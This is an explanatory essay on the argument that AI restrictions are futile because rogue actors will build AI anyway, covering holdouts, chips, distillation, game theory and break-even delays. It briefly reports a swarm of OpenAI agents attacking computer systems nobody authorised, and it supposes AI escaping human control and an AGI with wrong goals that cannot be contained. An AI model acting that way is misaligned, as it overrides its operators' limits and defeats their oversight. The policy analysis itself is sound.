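# The "rogue actors will build it anyway" argument against restricting AI development

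## What the argument claims

The "rogue actors will build it anyway" argument is an objection to restrictions on AI development, meaning binding limits on how fast or how far developers may advance AI capabilities. Its proponents say that determined developers will carry on whatever the rules are. Some conclude that restrictions would achieve nothing, and others that they would do harm by slowing careful developers and leaving the lead to careless or hostile ones.

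Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wants AI development to slow down but uses this argument against stopping it. In September 2026, he set off a long public debate with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he asked the industry to improve its models more slowly. He did so partly because a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) from his competitor OpenAI had attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and the first reason he gave was that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". His other reasons were the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely. President Donald Trump, who opposes even a slowdown, makes the argument more bluntly. In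 a September post that appears in TechRadar's *'Whoever wins AI, wins!' Trump warns 'traitors and leakers' to 'beware'*, he wrote that there is a conspiracy against AI and that "the only one that is happy about it is China".

### Four premises

Few people who use the argument spell it out. Call a developer or state that stays outside a restriction, or secretly breaks it, a holdout. The premises are then these:

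1. There will be at least one holdout.
2. The holdout can reach the capability that the restriction aims to hold back.
3. The holdout will get there so soon that the delay is worth nothing.
4. The outcome is no better than if the rule-abiding developers had built the system themselves.

Premises 1 to 3 are enough to support the futility claim that a restriction changes nothing because holdouts will build the same systems at about the same time. Premise 4 is then easy to accept, since few people would expect a system to do less harm because a holdout built it. Refuting any one of the first three premises answers the futility claim.

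The self-defeat claim is that a restriction makes things worse. This requires a stronger fourth premise, that the outcome is worse than if the rule-abiding developers had built the system, because the holdout is less careful or has worse aims. The claim also requires that the holdout overtake the careful developers, or at least gain much ground on them. Leavy (2026) argues this way in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. He sees two ways for the United States to win the race, by owning the freely available models that everyone else builds on or by being first to superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence), and he thinks Amodei's plan threatens both.

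Suppose a restriction delays a dangerous capability by a time *d*. Let *B(d)* be the good that people can do with that time, mostly through safety research, and let *C* be the extra harm expected if a holdout takes the lead. The futility claim is that *d*, and therefore *B(d)*, is close to zero. The self-defeat claim is that *C* is greater than *B(d)*, which can be true even when *d* is several years. Premise 3 therefore matters much less to someone who is very afraid of the holdout.

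In his September essay, Amodei puts a high value on *B(d)*. He thinks that with an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, researchers could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. As for *C*, WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) quotes his condition for any agreement with China. Either the parties must be able to check compliance with near certainty, or the agreement must be so limited that cheating would give no decisive military advantage. The second option would keep *C* small without requiring trust.

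The futility claim and the self-defeat claim cannot both be true of the same restriction, because a rule that changes nothing cannot make things worse. People still use them together. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* first says that the proposed limits will not work, then warns at the end that they would let other countries overtake America's leading companies.

Some other objections to slowing down sound similar but assume that a restriction would work. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, told NPR that a slowdown agreed privately among the big developers would lock in their advantage. That could happen only if their rivals failed to catch up in the meantime. In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) goes further and expects a pause to break the momentum of investment so badly that development might never recover.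 Either view gives people a reason to oppose restrictions, but they cannot hold it and also say that restrictions make no difference.

### Who the holdouts are

"Rogue actors" is a loose phrase that covers at least three very different kinds of holdout. (News reports also use "going rogue" for AI systems that escape their operators' control, which is a separate problem.)

One kind of rogue actor is a rival state with its own AI industry, which in practice nearly always means China. Such a state has engineers, money and data centres, and American law does not bind it. The word "rogue" hardly fits a state that declines to follow a rule it never accepted. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the common intuition that China would continue at about its present rate until it took the lead. A state may also join an agreement and later leave it. The Indian business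 newspaper Mint reports the counter-argument that a pause could not last, even if the United States and China managed to start one, because each is so afraid of falling behind.

A company that breaks or leaves the rules may already be at the frontier, so nobody doubts premise 2, but its offices, staff and bank accounts are within reach of a government. The main worry is about commitments that nobody enforces. Rodriguez (2026) points out that while a company holds back, its rivals can release something better and take its customers, and that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework says it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Minyang Jiang, a strategy executive at the lender Credibly, made the same point in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, saying that a company that pulls back loses ground to those that keep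 going. A law that covers every domestic competitor removes much of this pressure, though it does not reach companies abroad. David Bellamy, a researcher at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, told NPR that its model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Another kind of rogue actor is the small or covert group, such as criminals, terrorists, or a hidden laboratory. No treaty binds these groups and they do not care about the law, but they also have the fewest resources for building AI.

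Putting all of these under one name is misleading because different premises hold for different holdouts. Premise 1 is most likely to be true of criminals, since there is hardly any law that everyone obeys. Premise 2 is most likely to be true of China and the big companies. A speaker who combines the certain disobedience of criminals with China's ability to build is not describing any one actor. China may well satisfy both premises, but in its case premise 1 is a forecast about diplomacy that could turn out false.

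### What a holdout would need

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Knowing roughly what goes into one helps in judging whether a holdout could build it.

Compute is the computing work that AI chips do, measured in operations. TechCentral.ie's *The great threat from artificial intelligence* explains why so many proposals target it. Nobody can stop people writing code, but AI chips are scarce and expensive, and only a handful of companies make them. A crucial machine for producing the most advanced chips comes from a single Dutch company, ASML.

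To train a model, developers use chips to process enormous amounts of data and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, until it performs well. Before a large training run, they also try out many ideas at smaller scale. The term "research compute" covers both the experiments and the training.

Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a question. One answer takes very little compute compared with training, but a developer can run thousands of copies at once. This matters more now that AI systems do part of AI research, because a limit on training alone would still let a company use those copies to help design the next model.

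Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed to reach a given capability. Rodriguez compares it to a more efficient engine, which takes a car further on the same tank. Her example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in early 2025 released a model that rivalled the best American ones, reportedly using a fraction of the compute. As methods improve, a fixed limit on compute permits more capable models each year, and a holdout with few chips can do more with them.

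Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, with or without the owner's permission. It saves a developer part of the cost of discovery. ChinaTalk describes it as one form of "drafting", a term taken from cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. A follower can also draft by reading published research, buying older training data at a discount, or stealing secrets. Drafting is directly relevant to premise 3 because a follower who depends on the leader may slow down when the leader does.

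An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it. Publication is irreversible in practice because the developer cannot recall the copies.

### Building a model and misusing one

Much of what people fear from rogue actors is the misuse of models that someone else built. The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) describes a report of 10 September in which Anthropic disclosed that foreign actors, some of them in China, Russia and Iran, had used Claude for cyber operations, surveillance, fraud and weapons development. Google found similar uses of its Gemini model. This is good evidence that bad actors will misuse a frontier model if they can get access to one, but very poor evidence that they could train one.

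The Free Beacon article slides from one to the other. It begins with states that built nuclear weapons despite a treaty, but a few paragraphs later its rogue actors are Chinese hackers who used an open-weight model against Taiwanese government websites. The article concludes that limits on development come too late. That is true for models that are already public, since no limit on development will withdraw them. Rodriguez makes a related point as reassurance, that if governments stopped all work on more powerful models tomorrow, people could still use today's exactly as before. But the hackers did not need to be able to produce the model they used. For a small group, premise 2 usually depends on somebody with far more compute building a model first and then publishing it, losing it to thieves or renting it out carelessly. Restricting that developer therefore affects what the group can misuse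 later, even if the group ignores every law.

### Kinds of restriction

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, uses the term "capability restraint" for the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. The current proposals would do so in quite different ways:

- A pause stops frontier development for a time. Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, wants to negotiate one with China, NPR reports, to last until both governments can ensure that the leading AI systems will not escape human control. A ban has no end date. The bill that Barrett (2026) describes in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* would outlaw superintelligence permanently and create a federal department to police the industry.
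- A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The rule may require tests, or it may forbid larger training runs altogether. Rodriguez describes a ceiling of the stricter sort that rises slowly over time.
- A research compute cap limits everything a developer spends on research, including the small experiments that produce algorithmic progress.
- A waiting period is a required gap between training a new model and using it to develop its successors. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days in law, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's own voluntary wait is much shorter: Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives it as 14 days.
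- A release delay makes developers hold finished models back from the public, usually for safety tests. ChinaTalk notes that this does not slow the growth of capabilities inside the company, so strictly it is not a restriction on development. It does leave followers with less to copy.
- An export control stops companies from selling chips, or the machines that make them, to certain countries. It differs from the rest in that it acts on the holdout. Amodei wants to keep export controls in place while the United States seeks coordination with China.

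Some proposals tie restrictions to a model's capabilities. Under the checkpoint system Rodriguez describes, a company may build freely until a model shows a dangerous ability, and must then prove that it can control the model before going further.

The argument does not apply equally to all of these restrictions. A developer six months behind, as Bellamy estimates his institute to be, will not overtake a leader who waits 90 days once, but the wait would recur with every new model and the lost time could add up. The argument applies better to a permanent ban, because a holdout could take ten years and still defeat the ban's purpose, although ten years later is not "about the same time". The futility claim in its usual form barely applies to export controls, where the dispute is over whether smuggling and domestically made chips make up the shortfall.

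### A good reason, or a persuasive one

Whether the argument is a good reason to withdraw support from a restriction depends on facts about chips, money, copying, treaties and inspection, and on how much someone values the time the restriction gains. Its actual effect on people's support is a separate question of psychology and politics. Voters might dismiss the argument even if it is sound, and legislators might drop a useful bill because of it even if it is not.

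American polling does not show whether the argument persuades people. The Conversation cites polling in which large majorities of Democrats, Independents and Republicans favour more regulation of AI, at a time when the president was telling them that regulation would help China. The argument may have had little effect, support might have been even higher without it, or most respondents may never have thought about actors who would ignore restrictions. To find out, a researcher would have to present the argument to one group but not to a similar group, and compare their answers.

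## The case that restriction is futile or hands the lead to the reckless

People argue that restriction is futile or self-defeating for different reasons. Some point to how much a state could gain by building AI, some to how technical knowledge spreads, and some to what it would take to police a ban. Each argument rests on a different factual claim, so a reader can reject one and still accept another.

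### The prize is too large for every state to refuse

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, manages the Trump administration's dealings with China on AI. On 8 September 2026, he said in Washington that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this" and suggested that America's large defence budget would not protect the country, according to Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. A week later, he told the House Financial Services Committee that it matters "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

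Bessent's reason why the United States must not lose also makes a holdout likely. If the leader in AI can ignore everyone else's armies, China has as much reason to build it as America does. Countries also have an economic reason to hold out. Some opponents of an indefinite pause argue that AI able to do human work would enormously expand a country's labour force, so a country that broke a global agreement might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. They compare such a country to a tax haven. Tax havens have survived several attempts by governments to get rid of them because each one profits from undercutting the rest, and a country that broke an AI agreement would profit far more.

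But building AI takes scarce equipment, unlike setting a low tax rate. Bessent told the committee that AI runs on advanced chips and that it was very important to keep them from other countries. If export controls work as he hopes, a state may badly want advanced AI and still be unable to build it.

Governments will also want the system less if they expect to lose control of it, because building it first would then gain them little. So far Beijing has rejected slowing down. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, report that China's foreign ministry called Amodei's proposal "fearmongering", though they think this may change if Chinese companies find signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. In November, Bessent described a new dialogue in which the US and Chinese governments exchange practices for testing models and communicate about serious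 incidents. It includes no commitment to slow down, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Opponents of restriction have to defend the claim that at least one state able to build the system will go on thinking it is worth the danger, even if its rivals hold back.

### Knowledge spreads and methods get cheaper

Even if a government shuts down data centres, engineers will still know how to train a model. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, finds a "collective fatalism" in the AI industry, a belief that if people can invent this technology, somebody eventually will. He says anyone who accepts this will think an indefinite pause impractical.

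Falling costs make it more plausible that restriction is futile. Suppose an international ban on making chips raised the price of computing tenfold. Since 1945 that price has halved roughly every two to three years, and it takes a little over three halvings to cancel a tenfold rise. At that rate, computing would return to its earlier price within about seven to ten years, and algorithmic progress would shorten the wait.

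Some opponents of a long ban think the cost of training advanced AI could fall very far. The human brain runs on about 12 watts, so intelligence does not in principle require a data centre. On one estimate of the brain's computing power, developers could eventually train a human-level system with about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, an amount of computing that cost around a million dollars in 2023. Nobody knows how to do this, and we can't infer from the brain how long it would take to find out.

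The price calculation also assumes that chipmakers would keep improving their products at the usual rate while a ban severely restricted their industry, which is doubtful. Progress in algorithms is harder to slow, since researchers can test some ideas on a few chips and post the results online.

Restriction is futile only if rogue actors would build the technology at about the same time anyway, rather than just sooner or later. For this route to get them there in that time, methods and chips would have to keep improving at close to their present rate after the biggest developers stop paying for the work.

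### Rules bind only those willing to be bound

In a voluntary slowdown, the most careful developers fall behind first, because they are the ones who keep their promises. Several analysts who doubt that the current calls for a slowdown will succeed stress the pressure on companies. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts AI with the Asilomar conference of 1975, where scientists agreed on precautions for new DNA techniques. It argues that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do, and that Anthropic and OpenAI are each trying to dominate the market before they sell shares to the public. Martin adds that AI stocks fell in the week of the slowdown calls, so even a sincere executive has a strong reason to carry on. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) argues that the fiercest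 pressure on AI companies comes from one another, though they like to cite China as the reason they cannot stop.

Martin thinks the companies see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, however, assurance does not help. Each side does better by carrying on whatever the other does. The situation Martin describes is closer to what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each company would rather slow down as long as the other does too. Company A would rank the four possible outcomes like this:

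| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | Second best | Best |
| A carries on, B slows down | Best | Second best |
| Both carry on | Third | Third |
| A slows down, B carries on | Worst | Worst |

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI both backed Amodei's call, which fits the assurance game if they meant it. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, thinks they did not. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, quotes him as saying that all the companies want others to slow down while they keep running. Good inspection might be enough to sustain a slowdown if the companies are playing an assurance game, but if Ma is right, only penalties will sustain it.

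Leicht and Singer warn that if one major developer breaks from a consensus to slow down, almost as much risk remains, so they want the government to write the consensus into law. But such a law would not bind companies abroad.

The evidence on whether Chinese companies are less careful is mixed. The Korea Times cites figures from Concordia AI, a research group that follows AI safety in China, showing that Chinese researchers' monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. Yet only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported any safety test results alongside a release over the past year. Papers and published tests are both weak measures of how a company would behave with a dangerous model. This version of the argument supports the claim that restriction is self-defeating only if the developers outside the rule are close enough to take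 the lead and are less careful than the ones inside it.

### A short lead disappears during a long pause

House Speaker Mike Johnson worries mainly about America's lead. He told CNN on 13 September that "China will overlap us" if the government starts to regulate AI development (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). Two days later he told reporters that a moratorium would make America lose its edge, with serious consequences for national security (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). He also rejected a transnational agency to regulate AI, but he supported independent auditors and transparency, and said that companies should slow down if they want to.

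Johnson's last point fits badly with the rest of his argument. A given slowdown shrinks America's lead by the same amount whether companies choose it or Congress imposes it. He could reply that companies can speed up again as soon as China gets close, while a law takes time to repeal, but that would be an argument for a law that can be lifted quickly.

Some arithmetic shows how fast a lead runs out. Suppose two developers normally advance at the same pace and the leader is *L* months ahead. The leader then slows to a fraction *s* of its normal pace, while the follower works at a fraction *r* of its own. As long as *r* is greater than *s*, the lead lasts

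*L* / (*r* − *s*) months.

If the leader is six months ahead and the follower keeps working at full pace, a complete halt by the leader erases the lead in six months. If the leader slows to half speed instead, the lead lasts a year, and at three-quarters speed it lasts two years. But if the follower can manage only half its usual pace without a leader to copy, the lead lasts a year even if the leader halts completely.

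Bessent has given a reason to expect *r* to fall. Yeni Şafak reports him telling the committee that Chinese developers "distill from the US models", which he called a polite way of saying that they steal. The more China relies on copying US models to reach the frontier, the less likely it is to overtake the United States during a pause, so opponents of restriction who stress the copying weaken their case that China would take the lead. Johnson's warning holds only if the lead is small and the follower can keep up most of its pace alone.

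### Enforcement would be too weak or too intrusive

An agreement with China could change the calculation by slowing China as well. David Sacks, a leading AI adviser to Trump, thinks such an agreement would be worthless because nobody could tell whether China was keeping it. "We don't have trust and we can't verify", he said on Fox News. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) contrasts this with the Cold War. If he is right, slowing down would just let China win. Leicht and Singer also think the science of verification is at an early stage, but they say it is not yet clear what is technically possible, and they want governments and companies to invest in finding out.

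Some critics of an indefinite pause worry instead that enforcement could work but would be intolerable. As long as training a dangerous model takes a huge data centre, inspectors can monitor data centres, but if training becomes cheap enough, they would have to monitor people. To stop algorithmic progress, governments would also have to police what researchers tell one another, which many countries protect as free speech. If a country refused to join, the others might have to go to war with it or abandon the ban.

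The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined what such policing might look like for cheap, catastrophically dangerous technologies in general. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send a constant feed to computers. When the software detects something suspicious, an officer reviews the feed and may send a rapid response unit. The critics fear that the damage would outlast the ban, because people would have got used to surveillance.

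This is a serious objection to a ban that must last for decades, but a much weaker one to a pause of a year or two, since the critics themselves expect decades of falling costs to create the need for mass surveillance. Its strength depends on whether people will be able to train dangerous systems cheaply and secretly before a restriction has achieved its purpose.

### Why Amodei opposes a pause and wants a slowdown

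Amodei agrees with Johnson, Bessent and Sacks on one premise, that authoritarian states must not get the most powerful AI first. In September, he wrote that refusing to build AI would either deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments. He also thought building too quickly was reckless. He said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

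Amodei nevertheless wants the law to limit the pace. In November, he proposed five principles for legislation. Three concern oversight: risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with employee-like access. The other two would restrict development directly. One would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people, and the other is a broader requirement to pace frontier development.

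The premise that a country must not lose its lead can support both positions, because a country can give up part of its lead without losing it. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing America's lead. In the formula above, he would lower *s* by slowing American companies and lower *r* by denying China chips. Qi reports that Amodei also wants a crackdown on distillation by Chinese developers, which would lower *r* further.

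Amodei would like China to accept limits too, but does not count on it. According to Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he thinks the easiest agreement would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a shared speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. He wrote that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" under such a limit would give up "relatively little strategic advantage". Johnson objects to a moratorium, which Amodei did not ask for, but Sacks's doubt that anyone could check whether the limit was being followed does apply to this proposal.

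However, the fear of authoritarian states does not rule out every pause. The leader loses as much ground in a year at half speed as in a six-month halt. If America can safely slow down that much, it can safely halt for six months, provided that the follower behaves the same way in both cases. This fear is therefore an argument only against a pause that is long compared with the lead. Against a short pause, Amodei has to rely more on AI's benefits and on his belief that people can build it safely. He says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

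Amodei objected to the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 because he thought the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI in the extra months. His objection had nothing to do with holdouts. He now calls current models an almost endless source of insight. That makes extra time more valuable than it was then, whether it comes from a slowdown or a pause.

A version of the "someone else will build it" argument also helps explain why Anthropic builds frontier models. Amodei says that because a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI, how they build it matters enormously. He hopes a careful company can pull its competitors towards better practices, which he says works best when that company is in the lead. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A company that joins the race because of its competitors therefore gives them another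 reason to hurry.

Critics suspect that this has more to do with commercial interest than principle. FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reports that Bessent accused AI companies of asking to slow down together in return for a waiver of liability. The charge does not fit Amodei's essay well, because he asked for a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations, not for freedom from responsibility for the harm a model does. It fits OpenAI better, since OpenAI had backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harms involving AI.

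Qi reports that Amodei told CBS the "toughest dilemma" for his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down. If they carry on, his plan works only while America's lead lasts, which depends on how well export controls and limits on copying hold them back.

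## The case for restricting AI even if some developers ignore the rules

Some people steal, but nobody treats this as a reason to repeal the laws against theft. Such a law is worth having if there would be more theft without it. By the same standard, an AI restriction could still do good even if some developers ignored it.

The comparison with theft fails if a single violation is enough for a catastrophe. Each theft does limited harm, so a law that prevents nine thefts in ten prevents most of the harm. If an AI system could do irreversible damage to everyone, one holdout could cancel the benefit of everyone else's restraint. The police can also arrest a thief afterwards and return the goods. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that there would be no similar chance to correct a mistake with artificial general intelligence (AGI),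 meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. If an AGI had the wrong goals and enough strategic ability, nobody could recall, patch or contain it after deployment.

A law that some developers break can still make a catastrophe less likely or delay it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each developer of dangerous systems has a 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. With ten developers, the total chance is about 18% a year, and after three and a half years a catastrophe is more likely than not. If a law stops eight of them and the other two ignore it, the chance falls to about 4% a year, and it takes 17 years to reach the same point, more than 13 years longer. But this assumes that all ten are equally dangerous. If nearly all the danger comes from the two who continue, stopping the other eight achieves little, and if the eight were restraining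 those two, stopping them does harm.

### A rule cannot both change nothing and make things worse

In his 1991 book *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, the economist Albert Hirschman sorted the standard objections to reform into the perversity, futility and jeopardy theses (quoted in the blog post *Reactionary rhetoric*). The perversity thesis holds that a reform will worsen the problem it was meant to solve, the futility thesis that it will have little or no effect on the problem, and the jeopardy thesis that it will endanger something else of value. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (Sunstein, 2022) gives liberty and economic growth as examples of what a reform might endanger. In the AI debate, the claim that restrictions would defeat themselves is a perversity thesis, and the fear that enforcement would require mass surveillance is a jeopardy thesis.

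The futility and self-defeat claims exclude each other, just as a reform cannot be both futile and perverse. A futile reform can still put something else in jeopardy. People also combine claims of futility and perversity in other debates. The New York Review of Books gives the example of opponents of American gun control, who say that it would increase violence and also that it would have essentially no effect.

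An opponent of AI restrictions can try to repair the argument by saying that, under restrictions, dangerous AI would arrive on the same date but from a worse developer. This version is consistent, but only because the opponent has dropped the claim that restrictions are futile and kept the claim that they are self-defeating.

The Mises Review complains that Hirschman classifies arguments instead of answering them. It points out that critics who don't attack a proposal's aims can say little except that the proposal will not achieve them, so nearly any objection fits his scheme. The complaint is fair, because some laws do backfire and calling an objection "perversity" does not refute it. Hirschman's categories only help to show which claim an opponent has to defend.

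### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

An engineer may admit that frontier AI is dangerous and still defend working on it on the grounds that the company would otherwise hire someone else. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper, "It makes no difference whether or not I do it". His main example is a scientist who develops chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that the country would do better not to pursue this research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he refuses. Glover observes that a hired killer could use the same excuse, since somebody will always take the job. Few people would accept it from a killer, but anyone who judges actions by their consequences, as Glover does, will find it hard to refute.

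Glover first separates acts that make a tiny difference from acts that make none. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's meal. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl instead. Each bowl holds a hundred beans, so the villagers still lose their whole lunch, although none of them would notice what any one bandit took. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, and he calls this the principle of divisibility.

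The principle applies to the pace of AI. If a hundred companies together bring a dangerous system forward by a year, each is responsible on average for between three and four days of that year, even if nobody could detect any one company's effect.

Other outcomes have a sharp threshold. In an election that a candidate wins by a thousand votes, one more vote changes nothing. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the paper, says that in such cases Glover thinks an act that would make no difference is not wrong. But he thinks this is rarer than people suppose, because acts have side effects. A scientist who turns down the weapons job can look for more useful work, which the person who takes the job might never have done. A refusal on principle may slightly change what colleagues find acceptable, and it lets the scientist campaign against such research without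 looking like a hypocrite. These reasons are not always enough. Glover imagines an obscure scientist with a large family to support and hardly any chance of another job, whose refusal nobody would notice.

Glover also objects to the principle, taken from Alexander Solzhenitsyn, that evil may come into the world but not through me. He argues that other people may suffer so that one can keep one's hands clean. He also rejects the test "what if everyone did that?" when it ignores how others will actually behave. A state that applied it to nuclear weapons might disarm alone and be destroyed. On his view, a country therefore cannot justify a unilateral pause just by saying that the world would be safer if every country paused.

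However, his paper is about individual choices. If one engineer resigns, the company can hire another, but a law that closes the project stops the replacement too. Only someone the law cannot reach could then do the work. The argument is therefore much better as an excuse for one engineer than as an objection to a law that covers the whole industry.

### How believing the argument helps make it true

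Glover pays special attention to side effects that reinforce themselves, which he calls spirals. When fewer people buy a currency, confidence in it falls, and even fewer people buy it. Confidence in other people's restraint can collapse the same way.

In the assurance game, a company would rather slow down as long as its rival does too. If it values the four outcomes, from best to worst, at 4, 3, 2 and 1, it should slow down only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If each company expects the other to carry on, both will, and both expectations will prove correct.

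Abiri describes a similar pattern between governments. Washington rejects strict international caps on frontier models because it says authoritarian competitors would ignore them, and Beijing warns against any framework that might contain its progress. He says the only binding commitment in the declaration governments signed at the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety was to meet again. He also warns that even a rumour that a rival is months from AGI could lead governments to act before any such system exists.

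Companies with good intentions can still intensify the race. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz makes this criticism of Anthropic, which races partly to set an example on safety. He points out that it could set the example from second place, and Amodei concedes that this can work, though less powerfully.

Some people also profit when others believe that AI is unstoppable. Eisikovits (2024), in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, points out that AI companies make money when people adopt AI. He compares AI with smartphones, which seemed permanent until American school districts began to ban them. The comparison is weak for an arms race, because a school can ban phones without worrying about what the next school does. Eisikovits accepts that the argument about keeping up with China and Russia is a serious one in national security, but he objects that people who give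 in to it stop looking for ways to limit military AI together with their adversaries.

The pessimists may still be right. If a rival will keep developing AI whatever others do, trusting it to stop only gives it a head start. Beliefs about rivals matter only when a potential holdout's decision depends on what others do. That is plausible for competing companies and perhaps for China, but not for a terrorist group.

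### How long a delay has to be

A restriction that a holdout breaks may still be better than no restriction, provided that the delay is long enough and people use it well. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

A careful developer could build a dangerous system today, with a probability *r* of a catastrophic accident. If a law stops the careful developer, a holdout builds the system *d* years later. The holdout is more careless and would run a risk of 2*r* if it built the system today, but safety research halves everybody's risk every two years. When the holdout finishes, its risk is

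2*r* × 2<sup>−*d*/2</sup>.

Let *r* be 10%. After a two-year delay, the holdout's risk is also 10%, so the law makes no difference. After four years, the risk is 5%, so the law halves it. But if the holdout needs only one year, the risk is 14%, and the world would be safer without the law.

More generally, if the holdout is *k* times as risky as the careful developer and research halves the risk every *h* years, the law breaks even when the delay is *h* × log<sub>2</sub> *k* years:

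| Holdout's risk compared with the careful developer's | Research halves risk every year | Every 2 years | Every 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.6 years | 1.2 years | 2.3 years |
| 2 times | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |
| 4 times | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years |
| 10 times | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |

If research halves the risk each year, a restriction is worthwhile even with a holdout who is ten times as risky, as long as it delays AI development by a little over three years. If research is slow, the delay has to last more than a decade. How much delay a restriction could achieve depends mostly on chips, money and copying.

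The example also assumes that the holdout uses the new safety research. If it ignores the research, its risk never falls and no delay is long enough. Abiri reports an objection, which he traces to Nick Bostrom, that slowing down lets laggards use the leaders' safety discoveries without doing that research themselves, while they keep advancing capabilities. In this example, though, the delay is valuable because the holdout uses those discoveries.

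Another assumption that favours the opponents of restriction is that, without the law, the careful developer builds the system and the holdout's risk disappears. But the holdout might build its own system anyway, and the world would then run both risks. Stopping the careful developer would remove one of them even if it did not delay the holdout at all. To avoid this conclusion, an opponent has to argue that the careful developer's system would protect everyone from the holdout's. Amodei does expect carefully built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

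The risk of deliberate harm weakens the case for the law, because safety research does not make a hostile government less likely to misuse AI. If there is an extra 5% chance that the holdout uses the system to do something as bad as the accident, and *r* is 10%, the break-even delay rises from two years to about four. If that extra chance is 10% or more, no delay is long enough. People who mainly fear a Chinese victory can therefore accept every other number in the example and still oppose the law.

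Finally, there might be no holdout. Suppose a restriction either holds for four years, after which the careful developer builds the system at a risk of 2.5%, or fails after one year because a holdout builds it at a risk of 14%. The restriction lowers the overall risk if its chance of failing is below about 64%. So a restriction can be worth trying even if it will probably fail, though not if it is almost certain to fail quickly.

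### Whether speed buys security

In his article, Abiri responds to people who want to drop safety rules to win the AI race and "tidy up later", a position he calls the Regulation Sacrifice. He says it depends on three premises, all of which he thinks are false: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that regulation slows development enough to matter, and that reaching the frontier first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

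Against the first, he cites a public ranking of chatbots on which the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. At the time, the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China. If a lead lasts only months, it is a poor reason to accept lasting risks. But a short lead also makes it harder for a country to pause alone, because it can't pause for as long before losing that lead.

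Against the second premise, Abiri argues that good regulation need not slow companies down. The median time that the US Food and Drug Administration takes to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process, which he credits to fixed deadlines, clear requirements and more resources. This is evidence that a well-run review is faster than a badly run one, but not that it is faster than no review. He admits that bad rules do slow companies. He also notes that Chinese developers face delays too, citing a mandatory security assessment that held back the search company Baidu's chatbot for about six months. These points may reassure someone who worries about audits and testing, but they don't help defend a pause, which is meant to slow development.

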